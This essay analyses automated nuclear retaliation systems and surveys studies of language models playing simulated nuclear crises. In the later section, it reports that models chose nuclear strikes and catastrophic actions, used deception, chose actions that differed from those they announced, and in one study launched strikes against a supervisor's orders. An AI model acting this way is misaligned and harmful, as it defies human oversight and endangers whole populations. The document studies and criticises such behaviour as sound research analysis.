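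A government that wanted better evidence could run an automatic system for years without connecting it to any weapons and record when it would have launched. Ten years without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system would launch by mistake less than once every three years and four months or so, on average. If no enemy attacked in that time, the trial would not test whether the system could recognise a real attack.

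## Speed and the loss of pauses in a crisis

Automatic response systems could turn a single unauthorised launch into a nuclear war even if they worked as designed. Suppose two rival states each program a computer to answer every nuclear explosion on their territory with one missile. A crew on one side fires a missile without permission. The other side's computer detects the explosion and fires one back, the first side's computer does the same, and this continues until one side runs out of missiles. Better sensors would not help, because every explosion was real. The exchange would end sooner only if somebody had the time and the power to stop it.

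### How two automatic responses feed each other

Ordinary software already interacts in this way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) recounts how the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011. Two sellers had left their prices to software. Michael Eisen, a biologist who tracked the prices, worked out that one program set its price just below the other seller's, while the second set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent every time both programs had run. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers stepped in.

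Military alerts could follow the same arithmetic. If one state's computer sets its forces' readiness at *a* times the other side's level, and the other side's computer sets its own at *b* times the first side's, each full round multiplies the level by *ab*. A disturbance dies away if *ab* is below 1, but if *ab* is above 1, readiness climbs until it reaches its maximum or somebody fires.

With *ab* at 1.5, six rounds raise readiness more than tenfold. Officers who took ten minutes over each round would need an hour to complete all six, while computers that took ten seconds would need one minute. Leaders who needed twenty minutes to find out what was happening and telephone each other could interrupt the officers after two rounds, but the computers would have finished nineteen minutes earlier.

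Real forces could not keep up with this pace, because bombers need minutes to take off and missiles can fly for half an hour. Automation speeds up only the decisions, but a fast decision is still dangerous when nobody can recall the missile. Neither government can work out *ab* in advance, because each knows its own program but not its rival's.

### Where the main authors differ

Altmann and Sauer write about conventional weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and worry most about swarms of drones facing each other at close range in a crisis. A swarm that has to wait for its operators would lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to leave operators out of the decision. The software would then have a fraction of a second to decide whether a sudden movement was an attack. It could start shooting because of a glint of sunlight, or a harmless manoeuvre that the other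 side's software had carried out correctly. Armies cannot rehearse such an encounter, because it depends on both sides' programs.

During the Cold War's false alarms, missile flight times of ten minutes or more left time for a second check, and after the Cuban Missile Crisis leaders also had a hotline. Altmann and Sauer fear that the race for speed will remove such safeguards, and they conclude that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing". They acknowledge that this problem does not arise when only one side has autonomous weapons.

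Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* describes a slower route to the same danger. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he has warned that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory. Leaders who expect a very fast war may fear that they will lose it, or die in it, before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They may therefore adopt launch on warning or give officers launch authority in advance. In this account, people take the dangerous step themselves, possibly in peacetime and with months to consider it, and no automated nuclear system has to react to another.

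Johnson focuses more on leaders' judgement. *AI and the Bomb* treats inadvertent escalation as central to nuclear risk. Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder that states climb one rung at a time. According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book, Johnson thinks AI could add rungs and shortcuts, so each side misjudges how far up the other has gone. A government might see its own cyber operation as a low rung while its rival sees it as preparation for a nuclear strike.

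In a crisis, a leader has to show both resolve and a willingness to hold fire. This is hard to communicate even without time pressure, and Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, expects time pressure at machine speed to filter out the subtler signals. Johnson adds that in brinkmanship, leaders may mistake a computer's quick reaction for a deliberate order, because they tend to overestimate their own control over events and to think their adversary more disciplined and coordinated than it is. He thinks these risks outweigh any bargaining advantage, though he mentions that a leader may lose less face by backing down if the danger comes from machinery rather than a rival's will.

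Johnson's *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) includes a fictional "flash war" between the United States and China. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. At 07:20 an American advisory program recommends a show of force, and five minutes later the White House sends a bomber over the Taiwan Strait. At 07:45 China's program recommends a limited conventional strike on American bases, and military leaders approve it at 07:50. By 07:55 the American program has recommended a limited nuclear strike, and the United States then carries it out.

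Neither side in this story has fully autonomous weapons. People authorise the decisive attacks, and they have chances to pause but don't take them. The story is a useful warning about advisory software, but its outcome depends on Johnson's assumption that leaders would accept such advice within minutes. He admits that his arguments about nuclear crises are mostly deductive because so little evidence exists.

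Altmann and Sauer's mechanism requires automated weapons on both sides, while Horowitz's requires only a fear of losing quickly. Johnson's can work even when a person approves every attack. Horowitz helps to explain why a government might build an autonomous nuclear response system, and Altmann and Sauer suggest what might happen once its rival had one too.

### One crisis, with and without pauses

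A hypothetical crisis shows what the pauses do. Two nuclear states, North and South, both claim an island. At 9:00, one of North's drones accidentally hits a patrol ship from South, which begins to sink. The captain of a second ship jams the radio signals of nearby drones to protect the rescue, unaware that the jamming also disrupts a link that carries some of North's missile-warning data.

At 9:20, North's duty officers report the missing data to the defence minister. They suggest moving the mobile missile launchers, which an attack could easily destroy in their bases. The minister asks what else has happened, hears about the ship and holds back the order. By 10:00, the two governments have spoken, South has stopped the jamming, and the launchers are still in their bases.

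Now suppose that both states have automated these decisions.

1. **9:00:00.** The drone hits the ship.
2. **9:00:05.** South's software jams the drones nearby.
3. **9:00:10.** North's software registers a loss of warning data during a crisis, which its rules class as a possible preparation for an attack. It orders the launchers out and switches on automatic nuclear retaliation.
4. **9:06.** South's satellites show the launchers leaving their bases. South's rules call for a conventional strike on them before they can hide, and the software fires the missiles.
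5. **9:07.** North's radars detect missiles heading for its nuclear forces. They cannot show what kind of warhead the missiles carry, and the software launches North's nuclear weapons while it still has them.
6. **9:15.** The two leaders reach each other by telephone.

In the automated version, all the sensor reports were accurate and all the programs followed their rules. The jamming was real, the launchers moved, and South fired at them. But no rule required anybody to find out why the warning data had disappeared, which the minister did in the slower version by asking one question.

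Rules that lead to disaster are easy to invent, and a careful designer would avoid some of these. One person at the right point could also have stopped the escalation, for example by refusing to fire at the launchers. The crisis depends on automation on both sides and at several steps, and on a nuclear system that acts on warning, like the automatic mode Lowther and McGiffin propose. A system that fired only after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership would not have fired at 9:07.

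### A good deterrent and a bad crisis

A system that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating can still escalate a crisis, because the first nuclear strike may be a small one. Geist and Lohn argue that large automatic retaliation helps first-strike stability but harms crisis stability. Both effects occur because the system cannot pause before retaliating.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let *s* be the chance of an all-out surprise attack over some period and *l* the chance of a limited strike. Let *e* be the chance that a limited strike grows into all-out war when leaders are free to hold back. The total chance of all-out war is then

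*s* + *el*.

If a system automatically retaliates on a large scale, every limited strike leads to all-out war, so *e*, the chance that a limited strike escalates, becomes 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a surprise attack (*s*) is 2 in 10,000, the chance of a limited strike (*l*) is 10 in 10,000, and *e* is one half without the system. The total chance of all-out war without the system is then *s* + *l* × *e*, or 7 in 10,000. If the system halves the chance of a surprise attack and leaves limited strikes as likely as before, the total rises to 11 in 10,000.

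A defender of automatic retaliation could reply that fear of the machine would also prevent limited strikes. In this example, that fear would have to prevent more than 40 per cent of them before the machine made all-out war less likely. It might well discourage a deliberate warning shot, but it would do much less to prevent a strike launched by accident or by a disobedient crew.

Turning these systems on only in a crisis, as was intended for both Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode and the proposed Soviet trigger, makes the problem worse. It limits the time in which a fault could cause a launch, but the systems would be off in ordinary peacetime, when a surprise attack might come, and on during the kind of confrontation for which Geist and Lohn think they are least suited.

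Programming a smaller response would help only partly. A machine that answered one warhead with one warhead would not destroy a country over a warning shot. But two such machines could carry on the exchange described at the start of this section, and somebody would still have to judge whether the other side was ready to stop.

### The flash crash of 2010

Altmann and Sauer's best-known example of runaway software is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged in the afternoon and then recovered much of the loss within minutes. A fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures based on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

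High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for about nine minutes, then began to sell aggressively too. Their sales added to the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, as its instructions required. For another minute and a half the traders passed contracts among themselves, which kept the volume high even though few lasting buyers were left. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts worth roughly $1.9 billion, according to the regulators' report quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

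At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. FIA, a futures industry body, explains that the pause let new orders arrive to meet the waiting sales. When trading resumed, prices steadied. The pause had broken the feedback without anyone changing or switching off the fund's program, which went on selling into a rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

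This supports the case for pauses, but a pause is much harder to arrange in a nuclear crisis than in a market. The exchange could halt everyone trading the contract at once, so nobody lost by stopping. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority above two hostile states can halt both. A state that paused alone might expect its enemy to use the time to attack. Low prices also give investors a reason to buy, whereas a lull in a war brings in no outsiders with a similar interest in restoring calm. And nobody can undo a missile strike, whereas the exchanges later cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices.

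Regulators also learn from frequent small failures. Altmann and Sauer mention that miniature crashes happen every day, which gives exchanges many chances to adjust their safeguards. But an advisory committee warned that a five-second pause might be too short if important news broke at the same time, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Leaders in a nuclear crisis would face important news throughout and would need far longer than five seconds.

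The nuclear case is less alarming in one respect, because missiles and launchers take minutes to move, while traders' computers can complete a sale almost instantly. Leaders might use those minutes to interrupt an automated exchange before its next step, if they had kept the power to do so and nobody had yet launched a nuclear weapon.

### RAND's war game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study built around a war game, examined how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence and escalation in conventional crises and conflicts. Players commanded forces in which such systems were widespread and could choose how much autonomy to allow them. The game came a little closer to the problem than the flash crash, which involved no armies, or Johnson's flash war, which involved no real people.

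The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially attempts to de-escalate. In the findings that DefenceTalk reprinted, they explain that deterrence used to consist mostly of people trying to understand other people, but now also depends on how well people and machines interpret each other.

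The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This may be the most important finding for nuclear response, because it suggests that states could automate for reasons other than military need. If a leader increases automation to look determined and the rival does the same, both sides can end up relying on automated systems even though neither thought this the best way to fight. Lowther and McGiffin's plan to announce a switch to automatic mode could prompt a rival to automate too.

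The game shows that thoughtful people can lose control of a crisis in this way, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is. RAND called the study exploratory. The weapons were imaginary, so the result partly reflects how the researchers expected them to behave, and the players faced a conventional conflict, not a decision to automate nuclear retaliation. Wong and colleagues recommended running games with other scenarios and studying more closely which new systems might cause escalation.

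### Whether fear of speed would make states careful

Governments may see these dangers as clearly as their critics do. In his 2026 essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz sets out the case against his earlier warning. Leaders dislike limiting their options in a conflict because they want to control how far it goes. Armed forces test their equipment and want it to work, and they particularly want control over weapons of mass destruction. The greater the danger of a machine-speed nuclear exchange, the stronger these motives should be.

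Even frightened Soviet leaders seem to have rejected an automatic trigger, which fits this objection. Such caution makes it unlikely that two states will soon connect their nuclear missiles to computers that react to each other.

But leaders may keep the final launch decision for themselves and still automate much of what leads up to it. In the invented crisis, jamming drones or moving launchers would each have seemed a modest task to give a computer. Competition can also make leaders less cautious. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine except where events moved faster than human reactions. He added that the country might have to reconsider if a competitor proved more willing to delegate.

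Horowitz raises another objection that applies to *When Speed Kills*. Nuclear states already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, often under great time pressure. A faster defeat would not necessarily weaken their deterrent, because submarines at sea could still retaliate after an army had lost. The objection is convincing for a state with secure forces and separate nuclear communications. Horowitz acknowledges that it is less convincing where conventional and nuclear forces share a command network, because a conventional attack could then damage both.

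Faster analysis might also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose an enemy missile will arrive in 30 minutes, officers need eight minutes to detect and assess it, and carrying out a launch order takes ten. The leader has 12 minutes. If software cuts detection and assessment to two minutes, the leader has 18. Horowitz suggests that the extra time could allow more deliberate thought, and so make a hasty reaction to a false warning less likely.

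Johnson agrees that better tools could give commanders more time to make informed decisions, but he also expects AI to speed up war, which would take time away. For example, an enemy could cancel a six-minute gain by moving its missiles six minutes closer. Horowitz thinks the optimists and the pessimists may both prove right at different times, since people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little after it has disappointed them. He adds that nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter.

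Even if the optimists are right about time, their argument favours decision-support systems rather than autonomous response. Six extra minutes are valuable because a person can use them to ask a question or make a phone call. An autonomous system would analyse the situation just as fast, but nobody would use the time it saved.

A government could instead program an automatic system to wait a day before firing, which would give both sides time to talk. This would work only for a state whose forces could survive that long, and such a state could usually wait for a person to decide.

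## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

The advisory programs in Johnson's flash war are fictional, but researchers can now put real software into a similar simulated crisis and record what it does. Most of this research uses large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing and are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense was trying out five such models on military planning. An Air Force colonel on the team running the trial said the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term".

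In the experiments, a model usually plays a national leader and picks actions from a list that includes nuclear strikes. Some researchers found nuclear use in almost every game, and others found almost none. Much of the difference comes from how they designed the games and what they counted.

### Eight countries and fourteen days

Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each govern an invented country for 14 turns, each representing a day. The countries were named after colours and resembled real powers. Red refused to recognise Pink's independence, for example, and Orange wanted its historic borders back. On each turn, a model wrote its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions. It could take up to three per turn, not counting messages. The actions ran from trade talks to invasion, and only two, a tactical nuclear strike and a full nuclear attack, counted as nuclear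 use. Another model then described the consequences. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that their actions would have real effects and did not mention a simulation.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base in three scenarios: one neutral, one that opened with an invasion and one that opened with a cyberattack. They ran each model ten times in each scenario, for a total of 150 games.

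GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used a nuclear weapon. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear strikes made up between 0.13 and 0.21 per cent of actions. They made up about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, which is GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Its output gave "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for one nuclear attack.

These percentages make nuclear use look rarer than it was. Eight countries take hundreds of actions in a fortnight, so GPT-3.5's 0.21 per cent in the neutral scenario means an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per game, and GPT-4-Base averaged about 20. A model with no nuclear strikes in thirty games could still, at 95 per cent confidence, use nuclear weapons in up to about one game in ten.

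Rivera and colleagues also scored every action for escalation, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear strike, and averaged each day's totals across the eight countries. After the first turn the average was positive for every model, which they describe as initial escalation. But that result depends heavily on the weights. A defence pact scores 4 and a trade agreement −2, so a country that signed one of each would count as escalating. The weights less easily explain why GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26 over the neutral games. In some games, scores also jumped by more than 50 per cent in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the jumps.

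The researchers called the study a proof of concept and warned that the descriptions of the countries strongly affected the results. The models they tested are now several generations old.

### One catastrophic option

In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, in 14,400 runs. Each model worked through a crisis with a menu of actions that included one catastrophic option, such as a nuclear strike, and the researchers recorded whether the model chose it.

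*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that models took catastrophic actions and used deception without being told to, and that stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. The models also launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. This finding matters most for nuclear command, because the American system must guarantee that no weapon goes off without presidential authority. A model that sometimes ignores an order to hold fire fails that basic requirement, even if the test was unusual.

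### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. In each game, the models led two invented powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

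A turn went as follows.

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do, which could be different.
4. The game revealed both choices at once. The side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory, in proportion to the gap.

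A lead of five points won the game. Payne also gave any choice at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible learned that it was an accident.

The models chose from 30 actions. Payne scored these from −95, complete surrender, to 1,000, a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, but showed the models only the descriptions, not the scores. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved some concession. The mildest action they chose was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times.

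Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a game whose prompt warned of an imminent enemy first strike. The other two cases were accidents that followed less extreme choices by GPT-5.2, which had ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets" in one case and issued a final warning in the other.

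Payne takes this as a sign that GPT-5.2's training left it with some restraint even under extreme pressure, though he accepts that he can't prove the cause. The restraint made little practical difference, because a final warning is only one step below all-out war on his escalation ladder, and an accident at that point could start the war.

### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general 40-turn limit. The other 12 had to end within 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

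The deadline seems to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. The model lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six out of eight with a deadline. It reached the level that Payne counts as nuclear use in one of six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline (he counts both sides when a model played itself). If the games were independent, a difference this large in nuclear use would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

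Payne admits that the deadline may not be the only cause, because the deadline games also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another it was plotting to overthrow the government. As evidence that the deadline mattered, he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, even when told in the prompt that survival required striking first.

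The other models failed to predict the change. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened. On turn 19 of 20, Gemini predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered the tactical strikes that an accident then turned into all-out war. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended scenarios could wrongly conclude that the model is cautious, because it mostly avoided nuclear weapons in them.

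### Threats counted as use

The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. It appears to cover any choice that Payne ranked at 450 or above. That range starts with a limited nuclear strike at 450, but it also includes a threat against major cities (850) and the final warning (950), neither of which involves firing anything.

Payne mentions three occasions on which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games and no nuclear use followed, the number of games with nuclear use would fall from 20 out of 21 to 17, or 81 per cent. The figures for individual models could change more. Claude reached 450 or above in 12 of its 14 appearances, but in nine of those 12 it reached at least the level of the threat against cities, and the count does not show whether it had also fired a weapon.

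The rate also depends on whether one counts games or choices. The models made about 650 choices, and only 28 of those made before the last turn of a game were at 450 or above. The rate per choice is therefore between about 4 per cent, if no last-turn choice was that high, and about 11 per cent, if all of them were. Rivera and colleagues reported their results per action, so this range is the one to compare with theirs.

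### What the rules rewarded

Escalation was also a good way for a model to win Payne's game, because the side that escalated further gained territory and an all-out nuclear attack could end the game in victory.

The prompts also encouraged escalation, so it is not very surprising that no model made a concession. The first-strike scenario includes the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the one about the plot to overthrow the government includes "all options must be considered". Others include warnings that the country would lose its allies or its standing in the world if it backed down.

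Payne replies that the models received the same prompts and behaved very differently. In the alliance scenario, for example, Claude and Gemini got as far as threatening cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a hint that they might consider nuclear weapons. Claude opened one first-strike game by returning to its starting positions, citing uncertain intelligence about an attack. This is a good reply about the differences between models, but it does not explain why the overall level of escalation was so high. The rules and prompts could account for much of that.

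They also weaken Payne's conclusion that nuclear threats rarely deter. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, but he does not report how often they did so after other actions, and the scoring penalised de-escalation. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether an automated threat of the kind Schwartz and Horowitz studied would make a human government back down.

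### Models that held back

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, gave eight advanced models expert-written scenarios on crisis escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons, efforts to prevent it, and arms control. The models nearly always avoided nuclear use, but they chose nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use.

Part of the difference from Payne's results may come from the models. The benchmark also presents written scenarios instead of an ongoing contest for territory, so a model has less to gain by outdoing an opponent. If many of the choices that Payne counted as nuclear use were threats, the two studies' results are more similar than they appear.

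| Study | Models | Runs | What counted as nuclear use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 games | 2 strike actions out of 27 | 0 to 0.21% of actions for four models, about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Xu and colleagues | 12 | 14,400 | The one catastrophic option on the menu | Catastrophic choices without instruction, and nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | Any choice ranked 450 or above, including some threats | 95% of games |
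| *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* | 8 | Repeated runs of each scenario | Nuclear use as distinct from a threat | Almost none, but many threats |

The benchmark's findings on consistency are less reassuring. The same model often gave different answers when asked the same question again, and the most escalatory models were among the least consistent. A model's behaviour in a crisis often did not match its behaviour on arms control. Its choices also depended more on which state it was playing than on whether the prompt included a sentence urging a nuclear strike, so removing inflammatory language from a prompt would leave the stronger influence in place.

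The language of the prompt may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, could make models more restrained. It cites earlier work in which models made different value judgements when prompted in Arabic than in English, and in which prompts in other languages bypassed safety training.

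### Comparisons with human players

Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne had people play the same games as the models. Rivera and colleagues write that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models were. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his games remarkably high by historical standards, but this compares models playing a game with leaders who faced a real war.

People may also behave differently in an abstract game. Rivera and colleagues cite research by John Emery on war games that RAND ran in the 1950s, in which heavy use of computers made nuclear use more likely. Emery thought players needed a realistic setting to grasp how serious their decisions were. If he is right, human players might also have used nuclear weapons quite freely in a text game with numbered turns and a territorial score.

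*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compares national security experts with language models simulating them in a two-move war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that varied with the model.

The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether the researchers told them to write out a discussion among the players or to state the team's actions directly. The simulated players hardly interacted in these discussions, which is a serious shortcoming because one purpose of discussing a decision is to let people object. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

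This study's results look mixed, since models and experts agreed on half of the actions and the instructions influenced the outcome. Payne cites it as evidence that models are significantly more aggressive than human experts, but it is better evidence that a model is a poor substitute for a group of experts than that models are always more warlike.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors*, a paper from March 2026, makes a related criticism of simulations in general, arguing that researchers often place models in open-ended artificial worlds, while real crisis exercises have fixed roles, a limited set of actions and structured rounds of decisions. A fairer test would give experts and models the same exercise, with no reward for escalating, and repeat it often enough to compare how much each group's decisions vary.

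### From a game to a real command post

None of these models had authority to launch a weapon, and a model that escalates in a simulation might not do so if it had that authority. A language model produces text that fits its prompt, and a prompt about rival leaders in a nuclear crisis resembles much fiction and strategic writing. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about escalation than de-escalation, and that models may have picked up this bias. Payne suggests that models may have learned from Cold War texts that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Neither explanation has firm evidence, but if either is right, a model given real sensor data in a military format might act quite differently.

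A model might be more or less willing to use nuclear weapons in a real crisis than in a game. If games do not predict real behaviour, that is a reason to dismiss both Payne's results and the benchmark's finding that models nearly always avoid nuclear use.

The experiments also have little bearing on the simplest kind of autonomous nuclear response system, which would not need a language model. A fixed rule connected to seismic sensors gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs. The experiments are more relevant to a system that must interpret an ambiguous crisis or choose among responses, such as Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode if it were built around a language model. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

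### Unpredictability as a reason for exclusion

Critics of automation can accept all these objections and still argue that the experiments support keeping language models away from launch decisions:

1. A launch system has to act correctly in a crisis that nobody has been able to test it on.
2. Language models change their choices with the wording of the prompt, the state they represent, the deadline and sometimes from one run to the next.
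3. Good behaviour in tests therefore gives little assurance about behaviour in a real crisis.

This argument does not depend on any particular rate of nuclear use. Menus and prompts influence the models' choices, which makes the experiments poor forecasts but also provides the evidence for the argument's second premise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* similarly concludes that no method currently exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

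The models' behavior in simulated crises also weakens the argument, made by supporters of automatic retaliation, that a machine would make retaliation certain. A model that almost always avoids nuclear use might fail to respond to a real attack, so an enemy would have little reason to be deterred by it. A model that sometimes strikes against orders might launch when there was no attack, which would put the country that owned it in constant danger.

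Engineers could remove some of the variation. Rivera and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers partly random, and a military could turn that setting off. It could also run the model a hundred times and take the most common answer. Neither step would remove the effects of wording, because all hundred runs would use the same prompt, and someone would have to write at least part of it before the crisis began.

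Supporters could fairly answer that people are inconsistent too. A frightened leader with ten minutes left may also choose differently depending on how an adviser describes the options. Without more comparisons like that of Lamparth and colleagues, nobody can say whether models are less consistent than the people they would replace. Either way, copies of one model may all make the same mistake, which a large group of officers is unlikely to do.

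Models may also improve. The difference between GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 suggests that training can greatly reduce nuclear use, at least in one game. A model that gave the same sensible answer across thousands of prompts, languages and deadlines would weaken the argument considerably. Like most presidents, it would still enter its first real nuclear crisis untested.

Horowitz suggests in a 2026 essay in the *Texas National Security Review* that armed forces are cautious about their most destructive weapons. If he is right, results like these should discourage them from giving a language model launch authority, but they may be less careful about using one to summarise intelligence or draft options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* warns that even a model with no role in the decision may shape the information that reaches the person who makes it.

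## Why a human should decide, and when approval is only nominal

The practical objections to automatic response would weaken if engineers one day built a warning system that almost never failed, or trained a language model that gave the same sensible answer however a question was worded. Some critics would still object, because they think a person should make the launch decision however well a machine performs. If they are right, it matters what counts as a person making the decision. If a president approves whatever appears on the screen, the machine may have made the decision even though a human formally had the final say.

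### The argument from dignity

Sauer makes the moral case in his chapter of Boulanin's volume, in a passage about autonomous weapons in general. He calls it ethically questionable to hand a machine the human judgment that the law requires, "regardless of the machine's performance". His reasoning runs as follows:

1. The law of war requires human judgment about the use of force, for example in telling civilians from combatants and in keeping force proportionate.
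2. Respect for human dignity is a guiding principle, and under it machines should generally not make life-or-death decisions.
3. A weapon that selects and attacks people by itself makes such decisions.
4. Delegating these decisions is therefore questionable in itself, and a better machine would not remove the objection.

Sauer states the principle of dignity briefly and does not explain why it rules machines out. A common explanation is that a person about to kill can understand that the victim's life matters, and may hold back for that reason. A machine has only sensor readings, so when it decides, the victim dies without anyone having considered whether the death was justified.

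The word "generally" allows exceptions. Sauer sees little cause for concern in the Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because such systems usually fire at munitions and do not threaten human life. That exception could hardly apply to an autonomous nuclear response system.

When Sauer discusses nuclear weapons, he relies on the existential risk of a launch and the example of Petrov rather than on the dignity argument. Petrov's judgment drew on subtle clues, and Sauer expects no machine to match it in the foreseeable future. This argument is about performance, so it would no longer hold if a machine performed well enough, and only the argument from dignity would then be left.

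### Who would answer for a launch

A related objection is that nobody might be responsible for a launch. Someone should have to answer for a decision that kills on such a scale, but people can fairly answer only for what they decided or could have foreseen. If a program launches missiles for reasons that neither its designers nor its operators can reconstruct, there may be nobody who decided on the launch or could have foreseen it.

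In another chapter of Boulanin's volume, Jean-Marc Rickli attributes the problem to machine learning, because nobody can reconstruct how a learning system reached its decision. He expects accountability to become harder as armed forces put such systems into autonomous weapons, and harder still if anyone puts them into nuclear weapons, a case he treats as theoretical. His early example of unexpected behaviour is a 2016 hacking contest between autonomous programs, organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One program stopped partway through, and another repaired some damage in a way that crippled the machine it was meant to protect.

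Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* warns of a "liability-gap" if AI acts in ways nobody could foresee. Rickli adds that some armed forces might welcome the uncertainty because it would let them deny responsibility, although he thinks traditional forces dislike unpredictable weapons.

This argument is much weaker against a fixed rule. A leader who switches on a system that fires after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact knows what it will do, and is responsible for the launch much as someone who sets a trap is responsible for injuring whoever walks into it. If the system fires because of a fault, the engineers and the officials who approved it share the blame. A gap in responsibility arises only when the people who built and activated the system could not reasonably have predicted what it did.

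Accountability for a nuclear launch matters even though there may be no courts or voters left after a nuclear war. Much of its value comes before the launch, because a leader who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to check it more carefully. Also, not every launch would end in general war. After a single mistaken strike, governments would survive, and people would want to know who was to blame.

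### Whether the real objection is to the bomb

A defender of automatic retaliation could reply that the dignity argument is an objection to nuclear weapons rather than to automation. The complaint that nobody considered the victim makes sense when a machine shoots one person and spares another, but a president who orders a nuclear strike on a city doesn't consider individual victims either. The president knows almost none of them and cannot spare the children among them. If such a strike violates human dignity, it does so whoever gives the order, and the remedy would be to get rid of the weapon.

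This is a good objection to the idea that each victim deserves individual consideration, because no nuclear attack on a city can meet that standard. It is weaker against the more modest claim that somebody should consider whether anyone has to die. A president who believes an attack is under way can still decide that killing millions in return would serve no purpose. A machine with a fixed rule cannot make that decision unless its designers allowed for it.

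Supporters of deterrence see the same possibility of refusal as a weakness, because an enemy who thinks a president might show mercy may be more willing to attack. Automation would remove that doubt. The power to refuse is therefore the main moral reason for keeping a person in charge, but also a strategic reason for automating the decision. People who think a threat may be useful but wrong to carry out will find the moral argument very persuasive, but those who think the threat of retaliation must be certain will not.

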